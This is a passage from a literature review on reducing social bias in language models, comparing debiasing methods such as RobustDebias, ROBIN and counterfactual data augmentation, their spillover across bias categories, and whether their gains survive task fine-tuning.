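Gandhi and colleagues treated several categories at once. They continued the masked-word training of four encoders on 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion from HolisticBias, hiding the word for the people described, such as "dads" in a sentence about middle-aged dads. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with few sentences has little influence. RobustDebias belongs to a family of methods called distributionally robust optimisation, which in its basic form looks for

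the weights θ that minimise the largest value, over all groups g, of mean loss(θ; g)

RobustDebias trains the model to improve on whichever group it currently predicts worst. A small second network sorts the sentences into groups, giving extra weight to categories with fewer sentences, and the training loss comes from the hardest sentences in those groups.

Training on three categories together can't show whether reducing bias in one changes the others. Gandhi and colleagues came closer to testing this in a follow-up experiment, where they took the models they had trained on gender, race and religion and trained them further on other categories only. One set of new sentences covered body type, age and ability, and another covered socioeconomic class, nationality and sexual orientation. The table gives BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores, with those of an unmodified BERT from the survey by Meade and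 colleagues for comparison.

| Loss and category | Untouched BERT | Trained on gender, race and religion | Then on body type, age and ability | Or then on class, nationality and orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gender | 57.25 | 57.65 | 63.78 | 60.77 |
| Ordinary, race | 62.33 | 62.39 | 66.48 | 64.90 |
| Ordinary, religion | 62.86 | 64.95 | 65.52 | 66.96 |
| RobustDebias, gender | 57.25 | 52.25 | 56.05 | 53.79 |
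| RobustDebias, race | 62.33 | 56.67 | 58.67 | 56.51 |
| RobustDebias, religion | 62.86 | 50.89 | 61.74 | 52.09 |

With the ordinary loss, all of BERT's scores got worse when it was trained on other categories. Across the four encoders, 20 of 24 scores moved further from parity. This is the most direct sign of harmful spillover in encoders, although training with this loss hadn't reduced BERT's bias in the first place.

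Most of the gains from RobustDebias remained after further training on the sentences about class, nationality and orientation. After further training on those about body type, age and ability, BERT's religion score returned almost to its starting value. That set has 529,581 sentences, nearly seven times as many as the other, so training on it may simply have undone more of BERT's earlier training. RoBERTa didn't show the same loss under RobustDebias, as none of its three scores moved by more than 1.5 points in either round of further training.

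These figures call for caution because Gandhi and colleagues describe them in one place as coming from single training runs and in another as averages over five seeds. For one of the simpler methods they tested, the table also gives BERT the same three CrowS-Pairs scores before and after training, although its SEAT scores changed. The identical scores could be a copying error.

### ROBIN: repairing attention heads for gender

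Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, treated gender alone, but without retraining. An attention head is a component that determines how much each word in a sentence draws on the others, and the base-size BERT has 144 of them. Jahan's method, ROBIN, finds the 20 heads that respond most strongly in sentences with swapped pronouns. For each of those heads, it finds four directions in which the output changes most between "he" and "she". While the model is in use, it removes those directions from the head's output x:

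x′ = x − VᵀVx

where the four rows of V are the directions. In BERT, the average gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns fell from 46.0 to 19.1 percentage points on WinoBias sentences, and the gap also fell in DistilBERT and two versions of GPT-2. Ordinary language ability hardly suffered in BERT.

The gain didn't appear on StereoSet, where BERT's overall stereotype score went from 54.75 to 55.75, a change small enough to be due to chance. Jahan reports that some categories moved toward parity and others away from it, with no consistent pattern across models, but doesn't give the scores for each category. ROBIN used WinoBias both to choose the heads and to measure the result, so the gender gain may be partly specific to WinoBias sentences.

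### Decoder studies in which gains spread

The other experiments used decoders, so they are only indirect evidence about encoders. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) describes one in which Llama 3.1 was trained on PANDA, the set of rewritten snippets also used to train FairBERTa. PANDA covers gender, race and age. Measured by StereoSet, gender bias fell in all six languages tested. Bias about professions followed a similar pattern, although PANDA doesn't address it. PANDA doesn't cover religion either, and religious bias fell only in English and Spanish. Many stereotypes about professions are also about gender, so a gain may spread most easily between closely related categories.

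Lu, Isonuma and colleagues tested their own suggestion on GPT-2. They took hateful sentences about women, had GPT-4 pick out the words that made each one hostile or biased, and trained GPT-2 for 50 steps to make those words less likely. The loss is the usual one with its sign reversed:

loss = log P(word | the words before it)

| Category | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (treated) | 58.40 → 56.11 | 63.14 → 61.18 |
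| Race | 57.75 → 55.04 | 59.98 → 57.38 |
| Religion | 67.62 → 63.81 | 56.96 → 53.16 |

Bias scores for race and religion improved slightly more than those for gender, which would be surprising if reducing gender bias had caused the other improvements. GPT-2 may instead have learned to avoid hostile words about anyone. The changes are small (four sentence pairs for religion on CrowS-Pairs), and the researchers did not test a control model that unlearned unrelated text. They also did not determine whether CDA would have a similar effect.

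Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, left the main model's weights alone and steered its output with two smaller models. They trained an "expert" on anti-stereotype sentences adapted from Reddit and an "anti-expert" on stereotyped ones, using between about 500 and 1,000 sentences for each. The adjusted probability of the next word is proportional to

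P(main model) × [P(expert) ÷ P(anti-expert)]^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. With GPT-2 Medium as the main model and a separate pair of experts for each category, the StereoSet scores went from 65.58 to 63.12 for gender, 61.44 to 50.10 for race and 62.57 to 46.90 for religion. Gender improved least, the reverse of what Xie and Lukasiewicz found when they retrained BERT on swapped text.

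The team also trained experts on one category and measured GPT-2 Small's bias in the others. In most cases, bias in the untreated categories fell or stayed about the same. The exception was gender bias, which even experts trained on gender had reduced little. Experts trained on all three categories gave the best results overall. Tong and colleagues conclude that the categories are correlated, but each result comes from a single run.

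### Decoder studies in which other biases got worse

Chand and colleagues ran a much larger test, applying four debiasing methods to ten decoder models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias one at a time and scored every model on all four categories. One method subtracts a "bias direction" from the output of one layer, and another does so in five layers. A third instructs the model to avoid the bias. The fourth, BiasEdit, is the closest to retraining because it trains small networks that edit the weights of one layer.

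These results use icat, the StereoSet score that combines stereotyping with language ability. The targeted category improved significantly in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%), while categories that were not targeted got significantly worse in about 151 of 480 (31.5%). On average, retraining to reduce racial bias worsened the score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 points for profession.

Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest setbacks when models were debiased for other categories. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion as closely linked to other characteristics, but they also note that the test has few religion items. It has 78, compared with 976 for race, so a single item changes a religion percentage by 1.3 points. With so few items, chance alone could produce extreme results in both directions.

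*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) measured the effect of gender training on a wider range of categories. It used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In one example, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the question is which one is the bad teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other version describes the teachers' records, so the question can be answered.

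The researchers trained three decoders on 3,847 gender questions with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one given answer over another. Overall accuracy then rose in every category in all three models, but results were less uniform on the ambiguous questions. The table shows the change in accuracy on those questions in percentage points, and a dagger marks a statistically significant change.

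| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | +10.77† | +19.80† | +0.62 |
| Race | +6.55† | +11.55† | +1.48† |
| Age | +1.94† | +6.35† | +8.38† |
| Nationality | +4.19† | +3.25† | +3.12† |
| Religion | +0.93 | +2.42 | +2.83† |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.87 | −0.82 | +1.19† |
| Disability | +2.20† | −3.98† | +4.24† |
| Sexual orientation | −0.15 | −5.63† | −2.09 |
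| Physical appearance | −11.02† | −14.34† | −2.41† |

Paraschou and colleagues emphasise the harm to physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability, but only the harm to physical appearance is consistent across the models. Accuracy on sexual orientation and disability fell significantly only in Llama, and accuracy on disability rose significantly in the other two models. (Qwen's figure for sexual orientation may be a misprint, since its overall accuracy implies a change of about −0.2.) Of the table's 24 results for untreated categories, 13 are significant improvements and 5 are significant declines.

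Accuracy on ambiguous questions can also fall without bias rising, because a model that names a person when it should have declined to may pick either the one the stereotype points to or the other. When the physical appearance questions did supply the answer, accuracy rose by 9 to 25 points, so the models may have become more likely to name someone in this category whatever the evidence. The improvements are open to doubt too, because the training and test questions have nearly the same format. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about fairness from learning how to answer such questions.

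### Method, model or measure

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Because icat includes language ability, it can fall without any change in stereotyping. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60 while its language modelling score drops from 90 to 86, its icat falls by 3.2 points, the same as the average drop for profession when Chand and colleagues debiased models for race. Some of the spillover they measured is probably general damage to the models, since language ability fell in seven of the ten models.

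But using icat throughout wouldn't reverse the GPT-2 results. By a rough calculation from the scores reported by Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, GPT-2's icat rose for all three categories. For religion, it rose from about 78 to 84.

Model size is a poor explanation. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more language ability, so GPT-2, which is smaller than any of the ten models they studied, should have done worse. The model does affect specific results, since the same gender training had opposite effects on disability bias in Llama and Qwen.

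The difference in method looks like the best explanation. Both GPT-2 studies used hostile or stereotyped writing about groups, and a model steered away from such writing may become less hostile in general. Chand and colleagues tried four methods. Three of them subtract a direction or add an instruction, and each of these lowered the targeted stereotype score in fewer than half of its runs. The fourth, BiasEdit, lowered it in 72.5%. Many of their spillover results therefore come from runs that didn't reduce the targeted bias, and are little evidence of how reducing one bias affects the others. However, no two of these studies differ only in method, so this explanation is a conjecture.

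If this explanation is right, swapping gendered words in an encoder's training text should affect bias in other categories little more than the extra training alone would, because the swapped sentences are mostly ordinary ones in which only the gender has changed. The three BERT models that Meade and colleagues retrained would be enough for a first check.

Treating every category at once would avoid relying on spillover, and it worked best for Tong and colleagues, but their mixture contained only the three categories they tested. When Gandhi and colleagues added three more categories to RobustDebias's training text, BERT's StereoSet score rose from 52.25 to 54.32 with the smaller additions and 56.46 with the larger ones. They attribute the worse scores to the smaller share of the text about gender, race and religion, so covering more groups may mean a smaller gain for each.

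## Whether the gain survives task fine-tuning

Most of the scores so far measure bias in a language model before task fine-tuning. But websites and employers act on the fine-tuned model's output, so retraining helps the people affected only if some of the improvement survives fine-tuning.

A model can relearn its old biases from task data. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, point out that the texts may be unbalanced. In three datasets they used for fine-tuning, masculine words were 1.6 to 2.5 times as common as feminine ones. The labels can also carry a stereotype. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless sentences, but labelling the first as implying the second teaches the model that nurses are women.

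### Comparing error rates between groups

A hate speech detector makes a false positive when it flags a harmless comment:

false positive rate = harmless comments flagged ÷ all harmless comments

In an invented example, a detector flags 80 of 1,000 harmless comments (8%). Fifty of the 1,000 mention Muslims, and the detector flags 12 of those (24%). The gap is 16 percentage points, and people who write about Muslims have harmless comments flagged three times as often as people in general. The toxicity classifier that treated comments about Afghanistan and Italy so differently had a real gap of this kind.

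To cover many groups with one number, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, add up the gaps:

total gap = Σ | false positive rate for group g − overall rate |, summed over every group g

If three groups have rates of 24%, 9% and 5% and the overall rate is 8%, their gaps from the overall rate add up to 16 + 1 + 3 = 20. The score of 20 is the sum of the gaps for all the groups, not the typical gap for one group.

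For other tasks, the harmful error is missing a true case, so researchers compare true positive rates. If a classifier recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons from their biographies but only 65 of 100 female surgeons, the gap is 15 percentage points, and a recruiter who relied on the classifier would overlook more women than men. A third option is to compare precision, the share of a classifier's positive decisions that are correct.

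### Debiasing on one task and fine-tuning on another

Jin and colleagues make the best case that gains can carry over to tasks beyond gender. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a debiasing method, threw away the output layer, and fine-tuned the encoder again on a second dataset with no debiasing. Neither of their methods alters the text. One is adversarial training. The other, explanation regularisation, penalises a classifier for relying on listed words such as "muslim" or "black". It measures the importance φ of a word by how much the prediction changes when a program removes the word, and then minimises

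loss = task loss + α × Σ φ(w)², summed over the listed words w in the text

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the total false positive gap on about 77,000 template sentences that mention various groups. The detectors learned from posts on Gab, a social network, or on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Training | Gab detector | Stormfront detector |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 20.01 | 11.51 |
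| Other dataset first, no debiasing | 14.00 | 8.26 |
| Other dataset first, with debiasing | 12.23 | 6.86 |
| Final dataset only, with debiasing | 4.2 | 3.80 |

Debiasing on the other dataset cut the gap by about 40% in both detectors. But training on that dataset without debiasing produced 77% of that reduction for Gab and 70% for Stormfront. The remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Extra training alone explains much of the apparent gain, as it does with continued masked-word training.

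Debiasing during the final task worked far better than debiasing earlier, but it lowered the Gab detector's F1 from 49.6 to 43.4. With earlier debiasing, the F1 was 49.9.

Two other experiments give clearer evidence that the effect of debiasing itself can survive fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues split the Gab posts in half, debiased on the first half and fine-tuned on the second. The total gap was 10.02, compared with 17.67 when they used both halves without debiasing. The other experiment tested African American Vernacular English, which toxicity classifiers often mistake for abuse. An ordinary classifier flagged 21.2% of a large set of tweets in this dialect, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Earlier training on another toxicity dataset left the rate at 21.0%, but adding adversarial debiasing to that training lowered it to 18.8%. Debiasing during the final task raised the rate slightly.

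The approach failed on coreference. An ordinary RoBERTa scored 8.04 points of F1 higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs than on sentences that went against them. Training on biographies widened this gap to 10.54 points without debiasing and to 9.27 with it, so the debiasing offset only part of the bias that the biographies added.

Combining debiasing treatments was also unreliable. When the team used explanation regularisation on Stormfront posts and adversarial training for dialect in the same encoder, the Gab detector's total gap was 21.25, higher than with no treatment. Training on the same two datasets without debiasing gave a gap of 12.43. When the team treated bias related to group mentions, dialect and gender together, one version of the method produced a usable coreference system in only one of six runs.

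One way to keep fine-tuning from undoing the debiasing is to freeze the debiased encoder and train only the new output layer. Freezing the encoder lowered the Gab detector's gap to 7.82 but raised the Stormfront detector's to 8.24. It also raised the share of African American English tweets that the toxicity classifier flagged from 19% to 35%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a classifier with a frozen encoder is more limited, so it relies on crude cues.

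### Whether an intrinsic score predicts bias in a task

A lower intrinsic score is more useful if it also means fairer decisions in a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on static word vectors. They made vectors with different amounts of bias, used them to build coreference and hate speech detection systems, and compared the bias of the vectors with that of the systems. One of their methods for changing the bias edited the vectors directly. The other was similar to retraining on altered text. It removed up to 5% of the training text, either stereotyped sentences to lower the bias or anti-stereotype sentences to raise it.

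They trained hundreds of systems and found no correlation that held throughout:

- In English coreference, more gender bias in the vectors went with more bias in the system for one type of vector (word2vec) but not for the other (fastText).
- In English hate speech detection, editing the vectors produced a moderate positive correlation with the gap in hate speech missed, and balancing the text produced a moderate negative one.
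- In Spanish hate speech detection, there was no consistent relationship for women or for migrants. The systems were much worse at detecting hate against migrants, with F1 in the low 60s, than hate against women, with F1 in the high 80s.

Part of the problem was that the intrinsic test and the tasks used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with an intrinsic test built from the words in each task's test set. The correlations then become moderate to high for coreference but stay near zero for hate speech. Even vectors with an intrinsic score of zero produce a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1.

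*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar dependence in a language model. An intrinsic measure correlated strongly with bias in a task when computed on the task's own text, but had almost no correlation with it (r² = 0.025) when computed on WinoBias sentences. This raises doubts about CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, whose sentences don't come from any task.

### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

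Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, looked for the same link in RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. For toxicity, they compared false positives across 50 terms for genders, races, ethnicities, sexualities and religions, so this is one of the few studies to cover much more than gender.

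Before fine-tuning, the researchers drastically altered the encoder by adding random noise to its word vectors, replacing all its weights with random ones, or (for occupations) applying SentenceDebias, which subtracts a gender direction from the vectors. These changes hardly affected bias in the fine-tuned classifiers. The bias gaps in models with random starting weights correlated with those in the ordinary model at 0.93 across occupations and 0.64 across identity terms. After SentenceDebias, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she".

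A regression then compared the encoder's bias with the make-up of the task data.

| Change | Associated change in the classifier |
|---|---|
| Encoder's gap between "he" and "she" falls by 0.3 (log probability) | 0.5% in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates |
| Share of an occupation's biographies that use "she" rises by 10% | 6.5% in the same ratio |
| Encoder's negative associations with an identity term rise by one standard deviation | 3.7% in the term's false positive rate |
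| Share of the term's mentions that are toxic rises by 10% | 6.3% in the same rate |

The task data mattered more than the encoder's own bias in both tasks, but the encoder's bias had a larger effect on toxicity detection than on the occupation task. The occupation results concern only gender, so they may not apply equally to religion or sexuality.

One of Steed and colleagues' experiments supports treating the encoder. They removed every mention of the identity terms from the toxicity training data, so that RoBERTa could learn nothing about them during fine-tuning. Its pattern of false positives stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93, and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The pattern vanished in a model with random starting weights. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned the association from web text, where people often use "gay" as an insult. If so, retraining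 on better text might remove a bias that cleaning the task data can't remove. They didn't test this, since none of their changes to the encoder involved retraining on altered text.

### Encoders retrained on swapped text

Kaneko and colleagues tested such retraining, but only for gender. They continued the masked-word training of seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on news commentary with gendered words swapped. They also tried dropout and a method that pushes word vectors away from a gender direction. They then fine-tuned each model on three tasks: occupation prediction, sentence similarity and inference. The inference test uses pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". The first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second, so an unbiased model should answer "neutral" as often for men as for women.

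All three debiasing methods lowered bias on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a third intrinsic measure. After fine-tuning, the debiased encoders showed less bias than the original encoders on the sentence similarity task but more on the occupation and inference tasks. In the two encoders measured every 500 steps, bias rose during fine-tuning whether or not the encoder had been debiased first.

Kaneko and colleagues attribute the increased bias to the task data, because it appeared in more encoders on the datasets where masculine words were more dominant. But those datasets were also larger. The similarity data had 5,700 examples, the biographies 251,000 and the inference data 393,000, so longer fine-tuning could explain the pattern equally well.

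They also calculated a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) across the 28 original and debiased encoders, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Of the nine pairs of intrinsic and extrinsic measures, only StereoSet and sentence similarity correlated significantly after fine-tuning (τ = 0.38). For CrowS-Pairs, τ ranged from −0.17 to 0.12.

The paper presents this as a contradiction of Jin and colleagues, whom it describes as having tested only two datasets, both on gender. They used six datasets and three kinds of bias, and claimed only that the effects partly survive. The kind of debiasing may better explain the different results. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier not to rely on a word like "Muslim" when judging hate speech, and that plausibly transfers to another hate speech dataset more easily than equalized pronoun probabilities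 transfer to an unrelated task. Their failure on coreference, where the first task was quite different from the second, fits this conjecture.

The encoders in the 2022 study had only a short run of extra training, but training from scratch did no better in *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023). Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT and ALBERT models that Webster and colleagues had trained on swapped Wikipedia text to do two tasks: classify biographies into 14 occupations and detect toxic comments about men and women. They also tried swapping gendered words and names in the task data. The table gives the gap between men and women in true positive rates for occupations and in false positive rates for toxicity, where 0.135 means 13.5 percentage points.

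| Encoder | Task data | BERT, occupations | ALBERT, occupations | BERT, toxicity | ALBERT, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.118 | 0.115 |
| Retrained | Unaltered | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Original | Swapped | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Retrained | Swapped | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Retraining the encoder changed none of the four gaps by more than 0.004, well within the variation between runs, even though it had cut BERT's score on an intrinsic gap-filling test from 1.301 to 0.409. Swapping the task data had a larger effect, especially on toxicity. Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining the two. The combination gave the smallest occupation gaps, but its advantage over swapping the task data alone was also within the variation between runs.

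The researchers suspected that the retrained encoders still contained gender information that could be used in a task. They trained a classifier to distinguish the vectors of words like "mother" from those of words like "father", then tested it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "mechanic". With vectors from the original BERT, it classified 78% of these words as the stereotypical gender, compared with 75% after retraining. For ALBERT, the figure fell much further, from 83% to 63%, with 50% expected by chance. ALBERT's occupation gap still didn't shrink, so leftover gender information in these words can't be the whole explanation.

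Sellam and colleagues, by contrast, found a gain on pronouns in a working task. Webster and colleagues also found gains on pronouns and sentence similarity, but none on biographies. One possible reason is that a biography contains many clues to gender besides pronouns, whereas the pronoun and similarity tests depend on a single word. That would not explain why Kaneko and colleagues found that bias rose on the inference test, which also depends on a single word.

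### Swapping words in the task data

Since the task data has so much influence, an engineer might simply apply CDA to it and fine-tune on the result. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found that whether this works for occupations depends on the definition of fairness. For each of 28 occupations, they measured two gaps in the true positive rate:

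statistical gap = rate for biographies of women − rate for biographies of men

causal gap = rate with every biography rewritten as a woman's − rate with every biography rewritten as a man's

The statistical gap is between different people, while the causal gap is between each biography and a copy in which only words such as "she" and "Mr" have changed. The table gives the typical size of each gap in percentage points (the root mean square over occupations, averaged over three runs).

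| Treatment | BERT, statistical | BERT, causal | ALBERT, statistical | ALBERT, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.47 | 1.46 | 7.85 | 2.57 |
| Encoder trained on swapped text | not tested | not tested | 8.35 | 2.85 |
| CDA on the task data | 6.49 | 0.14 | 7.27 | 0.21 |
| Reweighting the task data | 4.63 | 0.38 | 4.27 | 0.39 |
| CDA and reweighting | 4.60 | 0.15 | 4.30 | 0.14 |

CDA during fine-tuning almost eliminated the causal gap but left most of the statistical one. This is because the model sees each biography twice, with the same occupation and opposite pronouns, so it learns to ignore the pronouns but not the other differences between men's and women's biographies. Suppose female surgeons' biographies mention children's hospitals more often than male surgeons' do, and the classifier associates children's hospitals with nursing. Changing "she" to "he" leaves the hospital in place,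 so the classifier mislabels both copies. The causal gap is then zero, but the classifier still mislabels a larger share of female surgeons than male surgeons.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a simpler model that only counts words, which let them adjust each word's weight by hand. When they set the weights of all gendered words to zero, the causal gap vanished in every occupation, but most occupations kept a statistical gap. In seven occupations, the two gaps had opposite signs before any adjustment. For instance, the model recognised female physicians 10.5 points more often than male ones, but rewriting a physician's biography as a woman's made recognition slightly less likely.

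Reweighting targets the statistical gap by giving more weight in training to whichever gender is rarer in an occupation. Combined with CDA, it reduced both gaps with no loss of accuracy. Steed and colleagues tried a related method, discarding biographies to even out the number of men and women in each occupation, but RoBERTa's gaps barely changed.

In a conflicting result from Tokpo and Calders's FairFlow experiments, swapping words in the biographies cut the true positive gap by more than half. A longer word list is unlikely to explain this, because in 2023 Tokpo and colleagues swapped names as well as gendered words and reduced BERT's gap by only about a tenth.

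Swapping gendered words in task data can also make a classifier less accurate on the sentences it alters. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, applied CDA while fine-tuning BERT on nine standard language tasks. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, performance fell by 1.4 points overall but by 3.4 points on sentences with feminine words. Sentences with feminine words had the largest loss of any group compared in eight of the nine tasks, although some of the groups are very small. Standard benchmarks contain relatively few such sentences, so a debiased model's average score can hide the loss. The researchers attribute the loss partly to nonsensical swaps.

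### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on retrained encoders still concentrates on gender. Parihar and colleagues retrained BERT with Context-CDA, their method of rewriting gender-swapped sentences with more context, and then fine-tuned it on sentence similarity, inference and biographies. Context-CDA left less bias than ordinary swapping on sentence similarity, but about the same amount on the other two tasks.

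Other researchers now study large decoder models, which people often adapt by prompting instead of fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) examines whether bias carries over when models are prompted, and notes that earlier studies covered only masked-word models and fine-tuning. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) asks whether reducing stereotypes in a large model makes its decisions about people in tabular records fairer, and describes the earlier evidence as mixed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that an intrinsic score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

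For religion, nationality and sexual orientation, nobody seems to have retrained an encoder on altered text, fine-tuned it for a task and then compared error rates between the groups. The materials for a test on sexual orientation already exist. Felkner and colleagues retrained nine encoders on news and tweets about LGBTQ+ people, and researchers could use the Wikipedia comments that Steed and colleagues used to measure how often a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments containing the word "gay".
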